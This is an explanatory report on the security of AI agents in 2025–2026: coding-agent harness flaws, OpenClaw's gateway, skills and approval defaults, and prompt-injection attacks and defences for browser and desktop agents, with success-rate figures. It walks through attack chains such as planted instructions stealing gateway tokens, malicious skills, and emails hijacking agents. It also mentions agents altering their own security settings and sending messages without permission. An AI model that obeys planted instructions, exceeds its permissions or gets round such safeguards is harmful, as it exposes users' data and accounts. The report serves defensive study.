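Gemini CLI has a comparable protection that ignores a project's settings and blocks connections to MCP servers until the user marks the folder as trusted. But in August 2026, Google's *Trusted Folders* still described the feature as "disabled by default".

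### Novee Security's repeated findings

In July 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security described his attacks on the automated workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use with their own coding agents. He said each of Anthropic's patches had led him to the next flaw. But he told Help Net Security that the fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy", that the workflow had dozens of checks, and that each patch closed the hole he had reported. His attacks also became harder to detect. In the last round he recovered secrets without connecting to an outside computer, writing any files or leaving a log entry, using a route that none of the earlier fixes had closed.

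Meged attributes this to parts of the harness relying on each other's decisions. He thinks a structural fix would check again at the point of use. A command that only reads files is harmless if the result goes to the project's owner, but not if it appears in a public discussion.

He also thinks that paying for each flaw can make a vendor think the problem is solved. Microsoft partly avoided this in 2013 by paying for new attack techniques, not just individual flaws. Novee sells automated security testing, so it benefits when people believe that ordinary patching is inadequate. However, the repeated rewards are some evidence that Anthropic took the findings seriously.

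Google's agent, Gemini CLI, had a different flaw. Meged found that it failed to enforce one of the operator's restrictions when it ran a command in a configuration Google recommended for workflows handling untrusted material. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and titled its response "Update to the Trust Model", which Meged approved of because it presented the problem as structural. According to Google's August documentation, an automated run stops with an error if nobody has marked the folder as trusted, but only if the operator has enabled this check, and the operator can still skip it.

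In Codex, the weakness was in workflows where several stages share a folder. One stage could leave behind material that the next stage treated as trustworthy. The sandbox prevents changes only to the sensitive folders on its list.

Anthropic's documentation shows signs of both approaches to repair. The classifier's first version had more than 20 blocking rules, and by November 2026 the published list had more than 40. One later rule covers links that carry confidential text in the address. Such additions resemble point fixes, although a model can apply a written rule to variations that an exact filter would miss. Other rules are closer to what Meged recommends. The classifier now checks where information will end up, and treats text in a public bug report or code change as a disclosure to outsiders.

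From version 2.1.302, automated runs of Claude Code start in manual mode unless the operator chooses another mode. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so Claude Code denies actions that need approval unless the operator has arranged approval in advance. This would stop many dangerous commands, but probably not the kind of attack Meged described, which used commands the harness already classified as safe.

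Keeping secrets away from the agent is a more reliable protection. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has access to passwords and keys while it installs the project's software, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic keeps a user's GitHub login outside the virtual machine where the agent works and gives the agent a temporary credential for that session. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't steal the original login, but could still misuse the temporary one or leak the project's code. A company that runs these agents on its own servers has to set up this separation itself.

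## OpenClaw, November 2025 to late 2026: an open-source agent repaired in public

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Its maintainers publish their code, patches and advisories, so outsiders can follow the hardening almost day by day. They fixed the best-known flaws quickly but did less to get the fixes to existing users. They tightened some defaults and loosened others, and kept patching new variants of the same mistakes.

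### Gateway, channels, skills and local execution

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It became Moltbot after a trademark dispute and OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that the program had collected over 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reported that the total passed 200,000 within weeks of the last renaming. Stars are bookmarks, so these numbers measure interest better than use.

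OpenClaw has four main parts:

- The gateway is a program that runs all the time and passes messages between the other parts.
- Channels connect the gateway to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services.
- Skills are folders of instructions, often written by strangers, that OpenClaw adds to the model's input. Users can download them from a marketplace called ClawHub.
- Local execution runs the model's commands on the user's computer.

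When the owner asks by WhatsApp for a list of this month's invoices, the channel checks who sent the message, the gateway passes it to a language model, the model returns a command to search the disk, and local execution runs it. By default, the agent also reads a checklist every 30 minutes, so it can act without being messaged. United Nations University reports that one developer's agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car while he slept, and that another developer's agent created a dating profile on its own initiative.

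### Two flaws in the gateway

The owner controls the gateway from a web page. In early versions, a link to this page could include the address of a different gateway, and the page would immediately connect to it and send it the owner's access token. An attacker who got the owner to click such a link could use the token to turn off command approval and run anything on the owner's computer. This flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was dangerous even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the attacker's web page could reach it through the owner's browser. The maintainers patched it at the end of January 2026 in version 2026.1.29, which asks the owner before connecting to a new address.

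In February, the security company Oasis Security found another flaw. Any web page open in the owner's browser could try to log in to the gateway on the same machine. The gateway limited failed password attempts from other computers but not from its own, so a malicious page could try hundreds of passwords a second. If one worked, the gateway accepted the page as a trusted device without asking the owner. The maintainers released a fix within about a day of the report, compared with an average of 29 days for the five coding-agent flaws of 2025.

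Both flaws came partly from treating connections from the owner's computer as though the owner had made them. The maintainers were still removing that assumption a month later. According to OpenClaw (2026), in version 2026.3.31 the gateway began requiring a token from programs on the same machine in one type of setup. The same release closed another way to bypass the limit on password guesses.

### Which addresses the gateway listened on

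In ordinary installations, OpenClaw's gateway accepts only local connections by default, according to an advisory listed by GitLab for versions up to 2026.2.9 and the July 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security*. Some security companies reported the same default, but others wrote that the gateway accepted connections from every network address.

The October edition of OpenClaw's *Security* explains much of the disagreement. By default, ordinary installations accept only local connections, but the container images for Docker and similar systems accept outside ones. People who installed OpenClaw on a laptop and people who ran the container on a rented server could therefore correctly report different defaults. Ollama's Docker package differed from its ordinary installation in the same way.

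An owner could also expose an ordinary installation by changing the setting or by putting a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. A reverse proxy receives requests from the internet and forwards them, so if it runs on the same machine, strangers can appear to be local users. By July the gateway did not treat forwarded requests as local if they came from a proxy that the owner had not listed. It also required a login by default and refused all connections if the owner had not set one up.

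### Counts of exposed installations

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | What the number covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages visible on the internet | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Different installations seen over 13 days | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses | 40,214 |
| Late March | Cato Networks | Matches in a live Censys search | Almost 500,000 |

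These figures cover installations that a scanner could find, including many that required an access token. Bitsight's total spans almost two weeks, so it includes machines that were online only briefly. SecurityScorecard counted more installations than addresses because one address can host several.

The 500,000 figure is the least certain. A researcher at Cato read it from a search during an interview and said the number had been about 230,000 a week earlier. Raw search results can include decoys and duplicates, as with the counts of Ollama servers, so 500,000 is better treated as an upper limit for March. The range of 20,000 to 40,000 for early February is reasonably well supported.

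About ten days after the January patch, SecurityScorecard judged that 12,812 of the installations it found could be taken over remotely. According to OpenClaw (2026), the maintainers added an automatic updater for one common type of installation in late February but left it off by default. Quick repairs help less when users are slow to install them. At the pace assumed in the first section, even a one-day fix would leave the average installation exposed for 21 days.

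### Malicious skills on ClawHub

At the start of February, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. This is the source of the 12% figure that HackerNoob.tips and others repeated.

Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed one of these skills. It was presented as a source of stock-market data from Yahoo Finance but did nothing with stock prices. Its instructions listed a program called "openclawcli" as a prerequisite. Windows users were told to download and run a file, and Mac users to paste in a terminal command that fetched and ran a script from the attacker's server.

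OpenClaw put skill files in the same trusted part of the model's input as the owner's instructions, so the model could not reliably identify these instructions as a stranger's. OpenClaw's rules about commands did not help either, because the agent only had to persuade the owner to run the program. The ClawHub download linked to the harmful code rather than containing it, so a scanner could not have found the code there.

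In February the maintainers began checking uploaded skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. In version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw also refused by default to install plugins, which are programs that run inside the gateway, if its own scanner found dangerous code. By July the maintainers had removed this block. Owners could instead write their own check, but few are likely to do so. The documentation gives no reason for the change, but the scanner may have produced too many false alarms, as Hugging Face's scanners did.

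### Defaults that tightened and loosened

The maintainers made one of their most useful changes before most people had heard of the product. Until January 2026, an agent might obey anyone who messaged it unless its owner had listed the permitted senders. According to OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), from that release unknown senders on six messaging services received a code, and the agent ignored them until the owner approved the code. The change came about three weeks before the first wave of published advisories, so it was not a response to them.

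| Release | New default | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw 2026.1.8 | Strangers need the owner's approval to message the agent | Tighter |
| OpenClaw 2026.2.12 | Outside programs that trigger the agent can't choose which conversation to join | Tighter |
| OpenClaw 2026.3.31 | Plugins with dangerous code don't install | Tighter |
| OpenClaw 2026.4.2 | Commands run on the owner's computer without a prompt | Looser |
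| By July 2026 | Plugins with dangerous code install unless the owner has added a check | Looser |
| A release after 2.0 | Sessions outside the sandbox can work with the same agent's other sessions | Looser |

The April change matters most because an owner who keeps the new default is never asked to approve a command on the computer. The maintainers called this default "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once". Anthropic also reduced approval prompts in Claude Code, but it gave the decisions to a second model, whereas OpenClaw's default removed the check.

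A sandbox could have limited the damage from these commands. OpenClaw already had one, and version 2.0, released in August 2026, added another for untrusted code. TechSpot reported that sandboxing remained off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, adds that the new sandbox was also off by default.

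Version 2.0 did improve other protections. Users can enter passwords and keys in a masked form, which keeps them out of the chat history and the model's input. But according to ClawBeat's summary, OpenClaw stores them unencrypted, so malware on the computer could still read them. The new version also narrowed permissions for owners who use approvals. According to OpenClaw's notes, an owner can see the exact command a recurring task may run and withdraw the permission. If an approved command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script hasn't changed since the owner approved it.

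### The maintainers' case for user choice

In the version of 15 January 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) called the agent "both a product and an experiment" and stated that no setup was perfectly secure. The aim was for owners to decide deliberately who could talk to the agent, where it could act and what it could access.

The July edition gives a fuller argument. OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted owner, who wants it to run commands and has the right to allow it. Approving each command would be a nuisance, and an agent working overnight would stop at the first prompt. The maintainers therefore describe running commands without approval prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". People who let strangers use the agent are supposed to set stricter limits or run separate gateways.

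Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that the more access users give such an agent, the more interesting and dangerous it becomes. Owners who accept that risk on a spare computer harm few other people. Approval fatigue also makes prompts a poor protection for many users, so removing the prompts reduces security less than it seems to.

The argument fails because, as the maintainers themselves concede, planted instructions can reach the agent through emails and web pages even if only the owner can message it. In their documentation, the maintainers advise owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. Letting the agent run any command outside a sandbox goes against that advice. Official warnings and bans by some employers suggest that many organisations did not accept the risk.

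The assumption of a single owner has also become harder to defend. In February the maintainers added a warning to their security checker for setups that several people seem to share (OpenClaw, 2026). Six months later, version 2.0 let an administrator invite other people into a live session, which TechSpot called the release's biggest addition.

The July documentation includes strict settings, called "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds", that prevent the agent from running commands. Making these the default, as CISA and its partners recommend, would be awkward for a product whose main appeal is that it takes actions. But a sandbox that is on by default, like the one in Codex, would still let the agent run commands, and the owner could loosen it for tasks that need access to the rest of the computer.

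### The 470 advisories of early 2026

Suwansathit and colleagues, who work at Texas A&M University, classified all 470 security advisories that people filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The advisories came in three waves:

| Period | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

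The first wave of reports came from a coordinated audit, and the second began while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first. The third was the largest, but it lasted almost four times as long as the second, so the daily rate fell by more than half. Researchers may have been running out of easy finds, or fewer of them may have been looking. Filing reports also became easier as the project improved its process for handling them.

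| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools the agent uses | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of these are ordinary software flaws that a patch can repair. But the 2.3% for the text the model reads greatly understates prompt injection, which exploits an underlying weakness in language models. Under the policy in the July documentation, the maintainers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a rule or a sandbox.

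The study's main conclusion is that OpenClaw made its security checks separately in each component, so repairing a mistake in one place left it in others. The clearest example is in the channels, where each of the 15 messaging services had its own code for recognising permitted senders. In Nextcloud Talk, users have a permanent ID and a display name they can change. OpenClaw accepted either, so if the owner had permitted "alice", any user could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The Telegram code had the same flaw with usernames, and a test in the project even treated this as correct behaviour. By late February the researchers had counted 13 advisories of this kind. They argue that one shared function for checking identities would have prevented all of them.

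Small flaws in different components could also combine into a serious attack. The researchers describe one that began with an instruction to the model:

1. The model used a tool with an attacker's address in place of the gateway's. OpenClaw connected to that address and sent its access token.
2. The attacker logged in to the real gateway with the token.
3. The attacker called a function that changed the list of approved commands, and added a malicious program.
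4. OpenClaw ran the program the next time the agent issued that command.

The maintainers fixed this in three places. Any one of the fixes would have broken this chain, so local repairs have some value, but they leave other chains possible wherever another component trusts something it shouldn't. The researchers worked from advisories and patches and did not measure how often attackers used such chains.

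OpenClaw's rules for approving commands had repeated flaws with the same cause. The rules judged a command by its text, which doesn't always reveal what the computer will run. BusyBox, for instance, is a single program that contains many small tools, including a shell. An owner who chose "always allow" for one BusyBox shell command had in effect approved every later one. The maintainers fixed this in late February. OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026) records a similar flaw with other programs that launch programs, fixed in version 2026.3.28. Three days later, version 2026.3.31 added special handling for four more such programs. Since April, these rules have not applied to owners who keep the default settings.

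The maintainers found a more structural fix for another problem, agents changing their own security settings. At first OpenClaw blocked agents from changing a list of sensitive settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, the list missed several, including the sandbox rules and the gateway's login. The maintainers extended it in version 2026.4.20. By July they had reversed the rule, letting agents change only a short list of harmless settings. New sensitive settings are now protected by default.

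### What users reported

Published advisories depend on what researchers choose to examine. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked at what users and developers complained about. They used language models to search more than 25,000 Reddit posts for security concerns and checked the candidates by hand, which left 162 posts. They then added 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page and assigned 521 labels from a standard list of software weaknesses.

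Access control failures made up 35.3% of the labels, followed by exposed data at 18.4% and injection at 16.7%. This broadly matches the advisories, about half of which concerned the gateway and the channels. The labels describe what people reported, and the researchers did not confirm that each flaw was real. One user complained that the agent had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) in six hours.

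When the researchers collected the 180 GitHub issues, 137 (76%) were closed, but maintainers also close issues they decide not to fix.

The researchers also collected 543 pieces of advice from Reddit comments. The most common was to limit the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating it in a container or on a separate machine (17%). One commenter advised people to write their own skills and trust nothing on the marketplace. OpenClaw includes most of the necessary controls, so people who read such threads can protect themselves fairly well. But its default settings let the agent run commands without asking and without a sandbox, and owners who never look for advice are left with those defaults.

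## Agents in browsers and desktops, 2025 to 2026: a weakness without a complete patch

A browser agent reads web pages and then clicks, types and fills in forms for the user, often while logged in to the user's email and shopping accounts. Any of those pages may contain instructions planted by a stranger. Since 2025, vendors have made their agents much harder to hijack this way. But their methods mostly lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and none rules it out completely, the way a patch can for an attack that exploits a memory overflow.

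### Why databases had a better remedy

Websites have had a similar problem, SQL injection, since the 1990s. SQL is a language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients with the command "find the records where the name is ..." and fills in the blank with whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types "Smith, or where 1 equals 1", in the right notation, adds a condition that is true of every patient, and the database returns all the records.

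The structural fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it can only treat the text as a name to look for. A developer who uses such queries everywhere doesn't have to anticipate what an attacker might type.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the page as untrusted, but the label is part of the same text, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concluded that there may never be a complete remedy for prompt injection.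 In conventional security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its rights on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually repair such a program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks developers can only limit what a confused model can do.

OpenAI took much the same position two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

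According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few developers had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins, and he fears a similar wave for AI products. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because those developers already had a structural fix and mainly needed a reason to use it.

The opposing view is that good system design can contain the problem even if attackers can still trick the model. David C accepts much of this, so the disagreement is narrower than his title suggests. He recommends using ordinary software to limit the agent's actions. He also cites a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. Under this rule, an agent summarising a stranger's email couldn't send messages from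 the user's account, because the stranger can't.

The dispute is over whether an agent under such limits is still worth having. It probably is for summarising email, but a browser agent that compares products and buys one has to read pages written by strangers and use the customer's account in the same task.

### Comet's disputed fix

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in July 2025. That month Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that Comet would follow instructions planted in a public comment on a web page. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, it requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's email and posted it in a reply where the attacker could see it.

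Browsers normally prevent one website from reading what another displays. An agent can bypass this protection without exploiting a browser flaw, because it can open both sites and copy text between them as the user could.

Perplexity released a fix within days, but Brave tested it and found it incomplete. A later fix appeared to work, and Brave published the attack in August. After further tests, Brave said that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of prompt injection, while Perplexity told reporters that it had repaired the flaw. Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked the attack Brave demonstrated but not all its variations.

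Brave had a commercial interest in criticising its rival Comet, but Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave considered all AI-powered browsers vulnerable.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent mode, in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), users soon demonstrated attacks on it. In one, copy commands were hidden behind a web page's buttons, so the agent could click them and put a malicious link on the user's clipboard without detecting it. The user might paste the link much later.

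By December OpenAI had automated part of the search for such attacks, in a process it calls a rapid response loop:

1. A language model playing the attacker writes text to plant, for example in an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against this text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text and tries again several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the strategies that succeed.
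4. OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore the attacks that worked, a method called adversarial training, and sends the new model to users.
5. Engineers use the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

In one demonstration, an attacker sent a user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas against this attack and given all users a newly trained model.

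OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's private reasoning. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI can therefore start fixing a weakness before criminals find it. But OpenAI published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the new model improved.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a similar process. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from automated attackers, human testers and real-world monitoring, and adds any new attack that succeeds against a current model. It uses the library to train later models and filters.

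Adversarial training falls between a point fix and a structural fix. The model may learn to resist attack variations it wasn't trained on, but its developers can't list which ones. OpenBSD's oldest flaws slowly ran out, but an attacker can reword a planted instruction indefinitely, so vendors can't expect attacks to run out in the same way, though successful ones may become much rarer.

### Restricted modes, confirmations and classifiers

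The vendors also put limits around the model. The early versions of three products had these:

| Product | Limits on access | Actions that need the user's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | No financial, adult or pirated-content sites; the user can grant or revoke access to each site | Publishing, buying, sharing personal data |
| ChatGPT Atlas, late 2025 | Optional logged-out mode, without the user's accounts | Consequential actions such as buying or sending email |
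| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | Sites relevant to the task | Opening banking or medical sites, signing in with a saved password, buying, sending messages |

Logged-out mode protects the user well during tasks that don't need an account. A hijacked agent could still visit a malicious site or give the user false information, but it couldn't read the user's email. Atlas also has a Watch Mode, which helps the user monitor and control the agent on sensitive sites.

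Confirmations differ in how reliably they appear. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome compares addresses with a list of sensitive sites and asks the user before opening one. Ordinary software does this check, so planted text can't stop it. For purchases and messages, the agent itself "will try to pause", which depends partly on a model identifying the action as important. In both cases the user still has to read the request, and approval fatigue is as likely in a browser as in a coding agent.

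Classifiers take over some of this work. Anthropic uses the same two checks as in Claude Code's auto mode, and an attacker has to get past both. Probes are detectors trained to recognise planted instructions in incoming text, and a classifier reviews Claude's proposed actions.

Google's equivalent of the second check is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's unfiltered text, so a web page can't insert instructions into its input directly. The critic has less information than the agent, but its decision is simpler.

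Google went further by limiting which sites an agent can use during a task. In the full design, a component that never reads untrusted pages decides which relevant sites the agent may only read and which it may also click and type on. For example, an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a grocer might be allowed only to read the recipe site but also to click and type on the grocer's. Instructions hidden in the recipe couldn't make it open the user's email, because the email site is on neither list. Chrome also restricts model-generated web addresses to known public ones, since an attacker could otherwise have the agent send out private text by putting it in an address.

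This is the most structural of the browser defences, because the limits hold even if the main model obeys the attacker. They help less when the task needs the sensitive site. For example, an agent asked to answer email must have the email site on its list. The first version of Chrome's system was simpler than the design and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Parker gave no success rates for attacks, though Google offered up to $20,000 to outsiders who could breach the boundaries.

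### Attack success rates

Anthropic has published the most figures for browser agents. Its *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, gave the first figures, and its November report on Claude Opus 4.5 gave more. In July 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, added a harder test.

| Published | Test | Model | Successful attacks without the safeguards | With them |
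|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios | Claude in the first pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | The same 129 environments | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks by professional testers | Opus 4.5 with its safeguards of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |

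In the last row, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 1.4% of the time when Anthropic first reported on it. The newer attacks succeeded about twelve times as often. The old safeguards prevented more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test, but only about a twentieth in the second. Changes to the model's settings and to the method of judging attacks may explain part of the difference. Still, a product that seemed nearly safe in November would have been easy to attack with techniques that professionals had developed by the following summer.

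Newer products did much better on the same kind of attack. With both layers of protection, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded, all in cases Anthropic judged to be of low severity. Without the protection outside the model, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in the July test and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, so a vendor's newer models aren't all equally resistant.

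With zero successes in 1,290 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.23% if the attempts were independent. But the ten attempts in each environment resemble each other. If each of the 129 environments counts as one trial instead, up to about 2.3% of similar situations could still contain a successful attack.

VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a graphical desktop without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the breach rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, 0.54% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's desktop test, compared with 7.14% for Opus 4.8, both without safeguards. The average for Opus 5 is a little misleading because all of the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, which works out to a success rate of about 7.5% in that scenario.

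Anthropic's system card also compares vendors on a set of 1,130 attacks that the security company Gray Swan assembled with government institutes and several AI developers. An attacker allowed 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but Anthropic made the comparison itself and tested models in a test setting, not finished browsers.

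All such figures depend on how hard the attacker tries. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested a range of published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed, including many that had blocked nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests. Anthropic cites this work as a reason not to rely on fixed collections of attacks, and describes its browser test as adaptive. But it doesn't say whether the testers developed their attacks against the finished combination of model, probes and classifier, which would be the hardest version of the test.

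### What a 1% rate means over 1,000 attempts

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of independent attempts, the expected number of successes is n × p, and

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
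|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 112 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 95% |
| 0.08% | 0.8 | 55% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. An attacker who puts the attack text on a popular page can reach 1,000 agents without extra work.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's finding that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some targets evidently resist almost everything while others fail quickly, so repeated attacks on a single target succeed less often than independence would predict.

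The same unevenness can help an attacker who has many targets. If 1,000 people use the same agent, a given piece of text may fail against all of them or succeed against hundreds. An attacker can subscribe to the product, try different texts on a private copy and release only one that works. The average success rate over all attempts then understates the danger. Anthropic's tests, however, give attackers advantages they would often lack in practice. The company points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they're attacking and risk detection if they try repeatedly.

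Willison (2025) called the pilot's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents were a good idea without completely reliable protection. That standard seems too strict for an agent that only looks up opening hours in a logged-out browser, where a rare failure does little harm. It's much more reasonable for one that can transfer money or read a company's email.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

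The strongest support for containment comes from CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It does for an agent something like what a parameterised query does for a database. Suppose the user asks it to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email:

1. A planning model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, send the report.
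2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before sending the report, the software checks whether a security policy allows this information to go to this address.

Anna's email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email. If an attacker had planted a false address in the email, the program would try to use it, so the fourth step is necessary too.

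On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in simulated email, banking and travel accounts, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, while an agent without the design completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks, a loss many companies might accept for an agent that handles payments.

But someone has to write the policies, and a policy that is too strict will bring back frequent confirmation requests. CaMeL also can't prevent false statements in an email from ending up in a summary. A browser agent often can't plan in advance, because what it should click next depends on a page it hasn't opened yet. CaMeL shows that designers can contain many attacks on tasks with predictable steps, but it doesn't solve the problem for the hardest browser tasks.

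Parker says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic. Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, which lets it respond to what it finds but also exposes it to planted instructions. Google accepted that risk and added the isolated critic and the site limits to constrain the planner.

### Looser defaults as the safeguards improved

In the pilot of Anthropic's Chrome extension, Claude asked before high-risk actions and could not open financial sites. Users could turn on an "experimental" autonomous mode, which was off by default. Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan in November 2025, and to all paid plans by August 2026. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the side panel approved actions automatically by default when it ran as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's general office agent. Claude could now open financial sites after asking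 the user, though Anthropic still blocked adult and pirated-content sites.

Anthropic had evidence for these changes, since attack success rates had fallen a long way and the classifier now reviewed each action. Even so, the defaults moved in the opposite direction from those of Windows. A better defence can also lead to more use, and total harm depends on both. If the success rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level while agents encounter twenty times as many attacks, the number of successful attacks doubles.

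Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information, and recommends a separate browser profile without sensitive accounts. As with the old hardening guides, users have to find these precautions and carry them out themselves. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for what Claude does in the browser, including purchases and messages. In Anderson's terms, that tends to keep the vendor's share of any loss small.

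### Windows agents with their own accounts

Microsoft set a stricter default for agents on the desktop. In October 2025 it announced a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that operates programs and works with files on a Windows computer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says the feature is off by default, as Recall had been since its redesign. According to SecurityWeek, only an administrator can turn the setting on, but doing so enables it for every user of the computer.

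The agent runs under its own account with ordinary rights, so Windows can apply different rules to it and distinguish its actions from the user's. It works in a separate session with its own desktop, called the agent workspace, and has only limited access to what the user is doing. This is a considerable improvement on the default accounts of Windows XP.

The preview still gave the agent access to some of the user's common folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop or Pictures, and required permission for the rest. Many people keep their tax returns and contracts in these common folders. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* warns that malicious text in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions, possibly leading to stolen data or malware. The separate account limits the damage to the computer but gives less protection to the files the agent needs for its work.

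Microsoft did make one useful commitment that it had not made for the account prompts in Windows 7, which was to defend the agent workspace's boundaries under its usual policy for security fixes. An escape from the workspace should therefore count as a vulnerability that needs a patch, even if planted text that fools the agent inside it does not.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* introduced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in early preview. Developers use this toolkit to specify what an agent may access, and Windows enforces the limits. The first versions offer two kinds of isolation. Process isolation limits the files and network addresses available to code that an agent writes, and adds little delay. GitHub has adopted it for its command-line coding agent. Session isolation gives a long-running agent a separate account and blocks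 its access to the user's desktop and clipboard. Microsoft also planned small virtual machines for riskier work, because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

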